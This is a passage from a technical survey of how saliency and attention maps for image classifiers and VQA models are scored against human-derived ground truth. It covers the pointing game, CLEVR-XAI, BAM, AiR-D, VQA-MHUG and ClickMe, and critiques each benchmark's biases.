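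The classifier also affects the score. Contrastive excitation backprop scored 78.7% on VOC with CNN-S, 80.0% with VGG16 and 85.1% with GoogLeNet. The photographs and the method were the same, so a researcher who compared two methods on different classifiers could easily mistake a difference between the classifiers for one between the methods.

A method's score can depend heavily on which layer its map comes from. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, applied Grad-CAM to different layers of ResNet50. At the last convolutional layer it scored 90.3% on VOC, but at most other layers it scored lower than always pointing to the image centre. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so its map can distinguish a dog from a cat only if the feature maps already do, which is true near the end of the network but not earlier.

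A method can score well in the pointing game even if its maps depend little on the class. For each of 1,000 photographs, Rebuffi and colleagues computed one map for the class to which VGG16 gave the highest probability and one for the class to which it gave the lowest. With plain excitation backprop, the two maps had a rank correlation close to 1. Yet that method scored 77.5% on VOC with the same network design, eight points more than always pointing at the centre of the image. When a photograph has one prominent object, a map that marks prominent objects will usually hit the target, whatever class it is supposed to explain. The difficult subset partly corrects for this because its photographs must contain a second category.

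Sagemüller and Verdier found an even simpler way to raise the score. Their method gradually replaces a photograph with a blurred copy and searches for the order of replacement that best preserves the classifier's output. Smoothing the maps tended to push their highest point to the edge of the image. In one example, the peak was in a corner in front of a dog's nose, although the map still covered enough of the dog's head to preserve the classification. Suppressing the edges of every map raised one variant's score on 100 VOC photographs from 52.4% to 76.4%. This step exploits centre bias without adding any information about the classifier. Sagemüller and Verdier also note that several researchers seem to have chosen their methods' settings by pointing-game score, which would favour such adjustments.

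### When the map for a sink marks the faucet

Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures. The map for the sink fell on the faucet, and the map for the skis fell on the ski poles. They explain that faucets and sinks often occur together, so the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet".

But this explanation describes what the network learned, not a defect in the map. If the network recognises sinks partly by their faucets, a map for "sink" should mark the faucet. The outline is also correct, since it shows where the sink is. The round is a miss only because the scoring rests on the assumption that evidence for a sink must lie on the sink.

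Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues interpret a similar map in the opposite way. Their classifier, trained on about six million stock photographs with user-supplied tags, produced a map for "father" that lay mostly on the child. They took this as a sign that the classifier's learned concept of "father" depends on the presence of a child. Both interpretations are plausible, but the maps alone give no reason to treat one as an error and the other as a finding about what the classifier learned.

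Covering parts of the image could help to check the map. If covering the faucet lowers the classifier's score for "sink" more than covering the basin does, the map was right. Photographs of sinks without faucets, and of faucets without sinks, would test the association further.

Sagemüller and Verdier argue that misses may be the most informative rounds, because they can reveal that a classifier uses something unexpected, such as the background. They still expect a good method to score about as well as its competitors, reasoning that when existing methods score highly on a classifier, the classifier must rely mostly on the objects. This is a fair argument against a method that scores 50% where others score 90%. It's a much weaker reason to prefer 90% to 85%, since the extra misses may be the rounds in which the classifier used the faucet.

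### Scores that use the whole region

The pointing game uses only one point in the map. Three other scores compare more of the map with the outline. In all three, $G$ is the set of pixels inside the outline, and $P_i$, which must not be negative, is the map's value at pixel $i$.

Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region, $S_t$, by keeping the pixels with a value of at least $t$. It then divides the area that this region shares with the outline by the area that the two cover together:

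$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_t\cap G|}{|S_t\cup G|}$$

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that IoU favours maps that fill the entire outline, although a classifier may need only part of the object. They propose two scores that need no threshold. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the outline. Rank accuracy takes as many of the map's highest pixels as the outline contains, $K=|G|$, and gives the share of them that lie inside:

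$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i\in G}P_i}{\sum_i P_i}, \qquad \text{rank} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_K(P)\cap G|}{K}$$

These scores can disagree with the pointing game even on a small image. Suppose a person has outlined a region of four cells in a four-by-four grid. Map A puts 0.30 on one region cell, 0.02 on each of the other three, and spreads the remaining 0.64 evenly over the twelve cells outside, about 0.053 each. Map B puts 0.16 on each region cell, 0.22 on one cell outside, and spreads the remaining 0.14 evenly over the other eleven, about 0.013 each. Map C puts all its saliency on one region cell.

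| Score | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | hit |
| Mass accuracy | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Rank accuracy | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.40 on average |
| IoU, threshold 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| IoU, threshold 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Map A's highest value, 0.30, lies inside the region, so A scores a hit. But its next three highest cells are all outside, where cells have 0.053 compared with 0.02 for the other cells inside, and nearly two-thirds of its total lies outside. Its rank accuracy of 1/4 is what a random map would get on average, because the region covers a quarter of the grid. Map B misses because its highest value, 0.22, lies outside the region. Its next three highest cells are all inside, so its rank accuracy is 3/4. B's IoU is much higher than A's at the lower threshold but lower at the higher threshold, where B's only remaining cell is the one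 outside the region.

Map C would be a perfect explanation if the classifier had used only that one cell. It gets full marks in the pointing game and for mass accuracy, but not for rank accuracy. Its other fifteen cells are tied at zero, so the next three have to be picked at random, and on average only 0.6 of them fall in the region. Rank accuracy therefore shares some of IoU's bias toward maps that cover the whole object.

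The same conflict arises with real maps. Zhang and colleagues also drew the tightest box around the high values of each map and compared it with the annotated box, counting an IoU below 0.5 as an error. Contrastive excitation backprop, which won the pointing game, had an error rate of 57.0%, while the plain version had the lowest rate, 38.7%. Contrast leaves only the most distinctive part of an object, which helps with pointing but makes it harder to draw a box around the whole object.

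A map should sometimes cover the whole object. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to produce masks for a classifier and graded the masks with standard measures for object outlines. The network was trained to leave enough of the image visible for a correct classification, while making the classifier as uncertain as possible when given only the hidden part. If a dog's head and its body are each enough for "dog", the mask has to include both, so comparing it with a full outline is reasonable. But the training also favours small, smooth masks, which look more like objects regardless of what the classifier uses, and this may also raise the score.

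### Grids of photographs

One way to account for context is to include it in the target region. In the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, researchers tile several photographs of different classes into one image and compute a map for one of the classes. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the photograph of that class. This is mass accuracy with an entire photograph as the region, and in a two-by-two grid a uniform map scores 0.25. The boat classifier would no longer be at a disadvantage, because the water is in the same photograph as the boat.

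However, evidence can still come from the wrong photograph. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives an example with two kinds of dog in opposite corners of the grid. The classifier had recognised each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of one affected the classifier's score for the other. A map that marks both dogs may therefore be accurate, even though anything marked on the second dog counts as an error in the evaluation.

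Rao and colleagues' variant, DiFull (for "fully disconnected"), rules this out. The network processes each photograph separately, with a final stage that computes the class score from that photograph alone. If a map for the top-left photograph marks anything in the other three, it is certainly wrong, and we can tell this without knowing what the network used inside the top-left one. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner, to catch methods that mark whatever looks like the class.

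They tested a range of methods on two classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, using only photographs that the classifier had recognised with at least 99% confidence. Grad-CAM, applied as usual at the last layer, did well on the ordinary grid. In DiFull it marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one of them could affect the score, again because it averages the gradient over the whole image. This error clearly comes from the explanation method, and the pointing game could not have revealed it because it accepts a point on any object of the right category.

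Input gradients had almost the opposite results. On the ordinary grid, their positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. In DiFull their localization was nearly perfect, but only because a photograph that cannot influence the score has a gradient of exactly zero. Excluding regions that cannot influence the score is a minimum requirement, and a method can meet it and still be noisy everywhere else. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot measure how a map distributes its values within the correct photograph.

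They also found that part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage comes from being applied to a late layer, because explaining only the last stage of a network is easier than tracing the score back to the pixels. When they applied two gradient methods to the same layer, both localised about as well as Grad-CAM. The methods were gradient × input, which multiplies each value by its gradient, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while the input changes from a neutral baseline to the actual image. On VGG11, pixel-level maps from integrated gradients even localised better than Grad-CAM after being blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide. But each photograph in the grid was only 224 pixels wide, so a map blurred that much can identify the right photograph without showing much about where the evidence lies inside it.

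A network with disconnected parts is unusual, so the researchers added an intermediate version, DiPart, which keeps the separate final stages but lets earlier layers use information from across the borders. The results hardly changed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a follow-up with the larger networks VGG19 and ResNet152, found that only a narrow strip around the target photograph gained additional values. Cutting the connections therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison. Both versions still use collages, though, which a classifier may process differently from the single photographs it was trained on.

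### CLEVR-XAI: rendered scenes and questions

Arras and colleagues went further and specified which object was relevant. They used CLEVR, a VQA dataset of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The program that draws each scene records the position of every object, and each question comes with a list of the steps that lead to its answer. Together, these give an exact outline of the relevant object without a human annotator.

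Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 scenes of three to ten objects. Each of its 39,761 simple questions is about a single object, for example "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The grey background contains no information about the answer, and the objects' random positions weaken the centre bias that helps so much on VOC. A method also cannot succeed by marking the most prominent object, because different questions about the same scene have different targets.

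The researchers trained a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and scored its maps on the correct answers. The table gives the mass accuracy for two regions, the target object alone and all the objects in the scene. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly the share of the value on objects that fell on the target.

| Method | Target object | All objects | Target's share |
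|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 89% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 73% |
| Guided backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 | 81% |
| Input gradients | 0.49 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 28% |

Guided backprop is a variant of input gradients that discards negative signals during backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation is the best method here, although it scored lower than always pointing at the image centre in one pointing-game comparison. Grad-CAM is the worst of the methods Arras and colleagues tried. Two-thirds of its value falls on the empty background, and the rest is only slightly more concentrated on the target than an even spread over the objects. Its coarse maps are part of the problem, since its mass accuracy rises to 0.29 when the target is large.

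These figures show each method at its best, because the researchers chose its settings on the benchmark itself. Integrated gradients, for example, needs a neutral baseline image. With a black image, the usual choice, its mass accuracy was 0.27 instead of 0.71. Someone applying the method to ordinary photographs has no answer key for choosing the baseline.

Arras and colleagues checked whether the network uses the target object by testing it with questions about colour, which nobody can answer without seeing the object. The scores hardly changed (0.87 for layer-wise relevance propagation), and they concluded that the network focuses on the target for other questions too. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because it relies on the maps to validate the outlines used to score them. The outlines are still a sound answer key for colour questions, since a network could not get nearly all of them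 right without looking at the object. For questions about shape, the researchers acknowledge that the network might also use the object's shadow, which lies outside the outline.

Even when the scene is controlled, the correct region can be ambiguous. CLEVR-XAI also has 100,000 complex questions, such as how many objects are to the left of a grey cube. The cube and the objects to be counted are clearly relevant, but it is less clear whether to include objects that the network had to examine and rule out. Arras and colleagues therefore made three outlines of increasing breadth for each question. The mass accuracy of layer-wise relevance propagation was 0.82 with the narrowest outline and 0.91 with the broadest. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same, so this ambiguity matters more for judging one map than for comparing methods.

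Guided backprop's good result seems to conflict with earlier sanity checks, in which its maps hardly changed when researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Arras and colleagues suspect that such checks are too far removed from explaining a real prediction. But both results can be right, because CLEVR-XAI includes only maps of a network that answers correctly and, presumably, from the right object. A method could do well there and still fail to show when a network relies on the wrong object.

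### BAM: two classifiers with different evidence

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested this directly by training two classifiers to use different parts of the same images. Their benchmark, BAM, contains 100,000 images made by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene. One classifier learned to name the object and the other to name the scene.

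They first confirmed that the classifiers had learned different things. When the objects were removed, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance level, while the scene classifier's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When the scenes were replaced by grey, the scene classifier's accuracy dropped to 9.8% and the object classifier's improved. A faithful method must therefore give a dog in a bedroom much more weight for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Human attention maps could not test for this difference, because a person's map of the picture is the same whichever classifier is being explained.

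The model contrast score measures this difference. If $G(f)$ is the average value that a method assigns to the object's pixels when it explains classifier $f$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Taking a difference matters because otherwise a method that assigned low values to everything would seem to avoid false alarms. Among saliency-map methods, Grad-CAM had the highest contrast. Guided backprop tended to give similar values for every classifier it explained, and its maps still showed the dog's edges even when the dog mattered little. This supports the suspicion that its success on CLEVR-XAI depended on the network using the object a person would expect.

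Two further scores measure false alarms within a single classifier. The input dependence rate is the share of pictures in which a pasted object gets less weight from the scene classifier than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and plain input gradients did best on it. For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the classifier's outputs almost unchanged, then checked whether the map for that region changed by less than 10%. For most methods other than Grad-CAM and input gradients, it changed by more than 10% in over 80% of the pictures. Someone looking at those maps would believe the dog mattered when it made practically no difference. Input gradients did well on both scores but had low model contrast, so even within BAM the best method depends on which error a user most wants to avoid.

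BAM also includes a case like the sink and faucet, but with a known association. Yang and Kim trained ten more scene classifiers, pasting a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest and of zero to nine other scenes, depending on the classifier. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the classifier recognised 97% of them with the dog and 78% without it. It had learned to use the dog as a clue, so a map for "bamboo forest" that marks the dog is correct, although an annotator would outline the bamboo. When all ten scenes had dogs, the figures were 95% and 93%, and the same map would be mostly wrong. Grad-CAM's values for the dog closely followed these changes in accuracy, while the other saliency methods' values changed much less.

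Grad-CAM thus ranks near the top on BAM and at the bottom on CLEVR-XAI. Object size probably explains much of the difference. BAM's objects take up a third to a half of the scene, and its scores average over the whole object, so a coarse map loses little. CLEVR's objects are often small, and any saliency outside their edges lowers the map's score. The networks also differ, which can have a large effect, as the pointing game results showed.

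Yang and Kim admit that a good result on BAM does not guarantee correct maps for real photographs. They argue that the benchmark is still useful as an easier test, because a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too. That inference is safer for errors that follow from how a method works, such as Grad-CAM's inability in DiFull to separate two photographs of the same class, than for errors that depend on the pictures. For example, some methods may respond more strongly to a pasted dog, which has unnaturally sharp edges, than to a dog that was in the original photograph.

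## AiR-D and VQA-MHUG: eye tracking of people answering questions

The workers who made the VQA-HAT maps already knew the answer to each question, and they used a mouse to mark regions of a blurred picture. In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) objected that such maps may not show where people's attention goes while they work out an answer. Das and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that verifying an answer differs from finding one.

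Chen and colleagues cite *Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), which found that mouse maps vary more from person to person than gaze maps, are more spread out, and are less reliable for choosing between models. *BubbleView* (2017) reports results more favorable to mouse data. On 51 photographs, maps of where people clicked to sharpen a blurred image had an NSS of 2.61 against fixations, the same as mouse-movement maps recorded in a laboratory. Neither result shows how a mouse map is affected when the person using the mouse already knows the answer.

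Sood, Kögel and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *VQA-MHUG*. They recorded the gaze of people answering questions, including 410 questions from VQA-HAT and 195 from AiR-D, the eye-tracking dataset that Chen and colleagues built. These are the average rank correlations:

| Human map | With VQA-MHUG gaze | With a centre blob |
|---|---|---|
| Another VQA-MHUG participant | 0.769 | 0.473 |
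| AiR-D (gaze) | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| SALICON (mouse, no question) | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT (mouse, answer known) | 0.612 | 0.339 |

VQA-HAT agrees least with gaze, slightly less than SALICON, the 2015 cursor study by Jiang and colleagues, which gave people no task. Centre bias explains some of this, because gaze and SALICON are both fairly central and VQA-HAT is less so. Applying the partial correlation used earlier for the fixation predictor to these averages gives roughly 0.55 for VQA-HAT and 0.53 for SALICON.

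The sharpened maps differ from gaze, but this doesn't make them worse as ground truth. Gaze includes the search for the relevant object, which a map of the evidence should arguably leave out.

### How Chen and colleagues recorded AiR-D

Twenty participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. In each trial they read a question for as long as they liked, saw the image for three seconds, and gave their answer to an experimenter. The researchers could therefore pair each gaze recording with the same person's answer and check whether the answer was right.

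The 1,422 questions and 987 images come from GQA, a VQA dataset in which a program writes the questions from a list of each photograph's objects, their attributes and their relations. Chen and colleagues kept only cluttered scenes in which the objects relevant to the question cover at most 4% of the image, so that people would have to search. One of the researchers then selected questions with a single correct answer.

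In *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), an extended version of the study, Chen, Jiang and colleagues split the participants at random and scored one half's fixation maps against the other half's. The AUC-Judd was 0.895, which is high, but they give no score for a centre blob on the same images, and a blob reached 0.78 on MIT300. The result shows that people looked at similar places, but not how much of that agreement comes from the question.

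### AiR-E: a score for each step of a question

Answering a question may take several steps, which a single map for the whole question does not show. Chen and colleagues reduced GQA's 127 types of operation to eight: select, filter, query, verify, compare, relate, "and" and "or". For the question "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", the steps are to select the jeans, relate them to the girl wearing them, and relate the girl to the bag. GQA's annotations include a box around each of these objects, so every step has its own regions.

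The AiR-E score measures how much of a map's attention falls in those boxes. It rescales a map $A$ to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, as NSS does, and averages the rescaled values inside a box $B$:

$$\text{AiR-E}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\frac{A(x)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A step that involves one set of objects, or needs only one of several sets (an "or" step), gets the score of its best-matching box. "Relate", "compare" and "and" steps need several sets, so they get the average score over the sets.

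The highest possible score depends on the size of the box. If $B$ covers a share $p$ of the image, the best map puts all its attention evenly inside $B$ and scores

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This is 4.9 for a box that covers 4% of the image and just under 10 for one that covers 1%. Scores for different maps of the same question are therefore comparable, but a higher average on "query" steps than on "and" steps may only be due to smaller boxes.

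AiR-E scores both human gaze and model attention against the same boxes, rather than treating human gaze as the ground truth. Like the pointing game, it assumes that the evidence lies on the objects the question names. The boxes are also questionable when the object in the question is missing from the image. For "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?", where the answer is no, Chen and colleagues use up to 20 objects in the scene, chosen from the types that most often appear with bottles. A map needs to match only one of them, so nearly any map that lands on an object could score fairly well.

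### People who answered wrongly

The participants answered 77.6% of the questions correctly on average. Everyone was right on 479 questions, and on 934 some people were right and others wrong. Chen and colleagues made separate fixation maps for right and wrong answers. The table gives their AiR-E scores, along with those of two kinds of model attention that the next part discusses:

| Step | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Model, over objects | Model, over a grid |
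|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| Relate | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 0.31 |
| Verify | 3.58 | 2.51 | 2.09 | 0.14 |
| Select | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Filter | 2.93 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Compare | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 2.53 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 0.41 |
| And | 2.26 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

People who answered correctly looked at the relevant objects more at every kind of step, but two things may exaggerate the gap. Most answers were right, so the maps for right answers usually average more people, which evens out stray fixations. This lowers $\sigma$ and raises the score even if people who answered correctly looked at the same places as those who didn't. Also, unless the researchers excluded them, the 479 questions that everyone got right, presumably the easiest, count only towards the first column.

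Even so, a gap of this size at all eight steps is probably real. Its cause is less clear. People may have answered wrongly because they never found the object, or they may have misunderstood the question and so looked elsewhere.

An ordinary whole-map score barely distinguishes the fixations of people who answered correctly from those of people who answered wrongly. The correct group's fixations agreed with one another at an AUC-Judd of 0.895 and with the incorrect group's at 0.872, presumably because both groups looked mostly at the same parts of the scene. Agreement between people, the usual check on ground-truth maps, would therefore do little to identify a map from someone who answered wrongly.

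Wrong answers distort a human attention map less when the map combines more people. With all 20 participants included, AiR-E was only slightly lower than with just those who answered correctly (3.95 against 4.17 for "query", with smaller drops elsewhere). Datasets with one or three people per question are much more vulnerable to wrong answers. In VQA-HAT, workers knew the answer, which at least kept them from marking evidence for a wrong one.

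Some of the errors may also come from the viewing conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 questions from ten benchmarks, with two possible answers each. Participants scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, but 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. AiR-D's three seconds lie between these extremes, so more time might have corrected some wrong answers and changed the gaze maps too. But on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, people with unlimited time still scored only 60.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Kang and colleagues suspect that a fixed-size screen made some targets too small to make out.

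### Attention over objects and attention over a grid

The VQA models that Das and colleagues tested spread their attention over a grid of cells. A later design runs an object detector and spreads attention over the boxes it finds. Chen and colleagues tried both designs in a VQA model called UpDown, each with two ways of computing the attention weights. Attention over objects scored far higher on AiR-E, as the table shows, and the results were similar in two other models, MFB and MUTAN.

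The difference in accuracy was much smaller. On questions with a "select" step, for example, the models with object attention gave the correct answer an average score of about 0.55, compared with 0.51 for those with grid attention, while AiR-E differed about tenfold. Much of the AiR-E gap probably arises because the detector's output and the answer key both consist of boxes around objects, so even a model that spread its attention evenly over all the detected boxes would avoid most of the background. The comparison doesn't include a score for that even spread, which would show how much the models' choice among objects adds.

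Chen and colleagues also checked whether attention to the relevant objects correlated with correct answers. For people it usually did, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.33 depending on the type of step. UpDown's object attention had a correlation of about 0.3 on "query" steps and mostly weak correlations on other steps. Its grid attention had a correlation close to zero on "query" steps and negative correlations on "relate" and "select" steps. They concluded that grid attention maps "do not reflect the decision-making process of models".

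This claim is stronger than the results support. On "compare" steps, grid attention correlated with correctness about as well as object attention did (0.21 to 0.24), and on "query" steps in MFB its correlation reached 0.17 and 0.22. More importantly, even a perfectly faithful map would have a low correlation if the model guessed from the wording of the question.

Their later experiment is more informative because it changed the weights. Replacing UpDown's attention with random weights lowered its accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, and placing the weights on the annotated regions raised it by 8.0. So the weights affect the answers, and the annotated regions contain evidence UpDown can use. But the model kept most of its accuracy with random weights, so a map of the weights leaves out much of how it answers.

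Models sometimes answered correctly despite poor attention. One answered a question about a bowl without attending to it, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on paper bowls being uncommon. Another attended to the wrong boys, who also happened not to be wearing glasses. Models also failed despite good attention, for example by attending to a policeman but not recognising him.

### How gaze changes over three seconds

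AiR-D has at least two questions for 299 of its images, so it can be used to measure how much the question affects where people look. The gaze maps for two different questions about the same image had a rank correlation of 0.709. When Chen and colleagues analyzed each second of viewing separately, the correlation fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.536 in the second and 0.439 in the third. The overall figure is higher than any of these, probably because it combines three times as many fixations. People seem to look around the image in a similar way at first and only then turn to what the question is about.

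Some of the decline may be unrelated to the question. Gaze was much more central in the first second, partly because the experiment lined up participants' first fixation with the middle of the image. The correlation between gaze and a centre blob was 0.47 in that second, compared with 0.15 later. People answering the same question may also look at increasingly different places over time, so interpreting the decline requires comparing it with their agreement in each second.

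Even so, the 0.709 matters when grading a model against one averaged map. A map of where people looked for a different question scores about 0.7, so a model map that scores 0.6 might contain nothing specific to its own question. The other question's map is therefore a much stricter baseline than a centre blob. Leaving out the first second would also help, but it would discard a third of the data.

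Matching model and human maps by task is another way to isolate the effect. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used gaze from people who were either searching for an object or viewing freely. Maps from Gemma, an open vision-language model, correlated at 0.70 with search gaze when Gemma was searching too, but at only 0.31 when it was predicting free viewing. A model that ignored the task would have scored the same both times. (*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also has gaze for two tasks, both of which involve describing a photograph.)

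To some extent, people also look at objects in the order of the question's steps. Between one and two seconds in, participants mostly looked at objects from the early steps, such as the jeans. Over the next second, those who went on to answer correctly moved to objects from the later steps, such as the bag, while the gaze of those who answered wrongly became less accurate. Models that compute attention several times in succession showed no such progression. In a stacked attention network, the design behind SAN-2, the first map already matched the objects of the fourth step best.

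Chen and colleagues present this as a gap between models and people, but it need not be a fault in the models. A person sees sharply only in a small area, so they have to find the girl before checking what is beside her, whereas the network receives the features of every detected object at once.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar point that people in general may look somewhere to rule out a distractor, or look back because they have forgotten a detail. The researchers recorded 7,109 trials of people reading charts, counting and searching, and trained a vision-language model to name image locations as it reasoned. Training the model to explain every human fixation brought those locations closer to people's gaze than using the fixations as a loose hint did (1.04 versus 0.84 bits per fixation, where people predicted one another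 at 1.97), but task accuracy was lower (55.9% versus 65.3%).

### VQA-MHUG: gaze on the question as well as the image

Many VQA models also compute attention weights over the words of the question. Sood and colleagues collected the first dataset of human gaze on both the question and the image. A desk-mounted eye tracker recorded the gaze of 49 participants as they viewed a question and then its image, each for as long as they needed. The dataset covers 3,990 questions from the second version of VQA, with gaze from three people per question. The researchers chose questions that were hard for models but that earlier annotators had agreed on.

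Participants' answers in VQA-MHUG were only 63.87% accurate. Some of the errors may be differences in wording, since an answer counts as correct only if it matches what earlier annotators wrote. Sood and colleagues averaged all three gaze maps whether or not the answers were right, so the flaw found with AiR-D is probably larger in this dataset. They also hid everything outside the gazed-at regions in 300 images and asked two new people the questions. The two scored 62.43%, so the maps leave out little that people need to answer the questions.

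The researchers then compared the maps with the attention weights of five models that won or came second in the yearly VQA Challenge between 2017 and 2020. Four of these attend to detected objects, and the fifth, a version of the MCAN model, attends to a grid.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation, image | Rank correlation, question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, objects | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
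| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

On images, all five models match people better than the centre blob does (0.473) and worse than another person does (0.769), though the grid version of MCAN is only just above the blob. Among the four object-based models, the more accurate ones match people better, which is the trend that Das and colleagues thought they saw in VQA-HAT. The grid version of MCAN is the most accurate of the five but does not follow this trend. The two versions of MCAN are the most useful comparison because they share most of their design. Changing from objects to a grid raised accuracy by three points and lowered agreement with people by 0.093.

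The correlations for the question are low, and negative for three of the models. How the researchers extracted the weights may partly explain this. In Pythia and MFB, which have the highest scores, the weights apply to the question's words before the model combines them with the image. In MCAN they come from the end of a transformer, where, as Abnar and Zuidema described, a large weight on a token no longer corresponds to one word. The question also has no human ceiling, so it is hard to judge how low 0.251 is.

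### Agreement on the question and correct answers

Averages over the whole dataset can hide a relation between agreement and accuracy on individual questions. Sood and colleagues therefore fitted an ordinal logistic regression for each model, which predicts how accurate its answer to a question will be. If $Y$ is the accuracy, sorted into ordered levels $k$, and $\rho_q$ and $\rho_v$ are the model's correlations with human gaze on the question and the image, the usual form is

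$$\log\frac{P(Y>k)}{P(Y\le k)} = \beta_1\rho_q + \beta_2\rho_v + \beta_3\,\rho_q\rho_v - \alpha_k$$

All five models tended to answer more accurately when their attention to the question text was closer to people's. The coefficients were between 2.2 and 5.5 times their standard errors. Agreement with human attention on the image clearly predicted accuracy for BAN and the grid version of MCAN and was a borderline predictor for Pythia, but it did not predict accuracy for MFB or the object version of MCAN.

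Sood and colleagues conclude that making models read questions more as people do will improve their accuracy, but their regression can't establish this. With almost 4,000 questions, even a small effect can be statistically significant, and they don't report how many points of accuracy the effect amounts to. The effect also doesn't hold across models, since both versions of MCAN have negative correlations with human attention on the question and are more accurate than Pythia and MFB.

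Question type alone could also produce the relation. A short question such as "What color is the bus?" may be easy to answer and have one or two words that people and models both single out, while a long question about reading a sign is harder to answer and its key words are harder to pick out. Sood and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 types, such as colour, counting and reading, so repeating the regression within each type would be a simple way to test this.

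## ClickMe: more accurate image classifiers that match people less

Das and colleagues suggested, based on two VQA models, that models match people slightly better as they become more accurate. Later studies of image classifiers tested this idea on far more models, and the largest study reached the opposite conclusion. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 classifiers with human attention maps and found that the most accurate matched people less than some weaker ones did. The maps came from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe, in which a player reveals the parts of a photograph that a partner needs to recognise it.

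### Clicktionary: one person reveals, another guesses

In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) paired people online as teacher and student. The teacher saw a photograph, while the student saw a blank square and had to type what the photograph showed. Wherever the teacher moved the mouse over the photograph, the student saw an 18-by-18-pixel square of the 300-by-300-pixel image. Pairs scored better the fewer squares they needed, so the teacher had a reason to start with the most informative part.

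The rules limited other ways of giving hints. Once the teacher started, squares kept appearing at the cursor until the round ended, and each new square had to lie next to the last. A teacher who could place squares anywhere might have drawn the object's shape with them. The image also started blank, so students got no help from its general layout, which was visible in VQA-HAT's blurred images.

Averaging the squares over all pairs gives a human attention map for each photograph. The first two experiments each used 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories that researchers use to train and test most classifiers. When the researchers split the players at random into two groups, the groups' maps had an average rank correlation of 0.88 in the first experiment (46 people) and 0.79 in the second (14 people). But more skilled pairs, who needed few squares, produced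 more concentrated maps than pairs who needed many.

Clicktionary maps have little in common with where people look when they have no task. In a third experiment, on photographs from SALICON, players' maps agreed with one another at 0.85 but with SALICON's mouse-tracking maps at only 0.14. Clicktionary records what people think someone else needs to see, so its maps aren't a replacement for eye tracking.

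### ClickMe: a neural network as the partner

Pairing up players was too slow to cover more than a few hundred images, so *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the student with a neural network, VGG16. In ClickMe, the player sees a photograph labeled with its category and paints over the most informative parts. The network receives only those parts of the image. To speed up the game, each revealed square has roughly twice the area of the one the player painted. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. The 1,235 participants played an average of 380 images each and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, or about 2.4 per photograph.

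With VGG16 as the new partner, players earned more points the sooner the network recognised the object, so the game rewarded them for revealing the parts VGG16 needed. Over a few hundred rounds, a player might have learned which parts worked fastest. If so, the maps partly describe VGG16, and using them as ground truth would favour networks that resemble it. Newer, more accurate networks could then seem to match people less only because they resemble VGG16 less.

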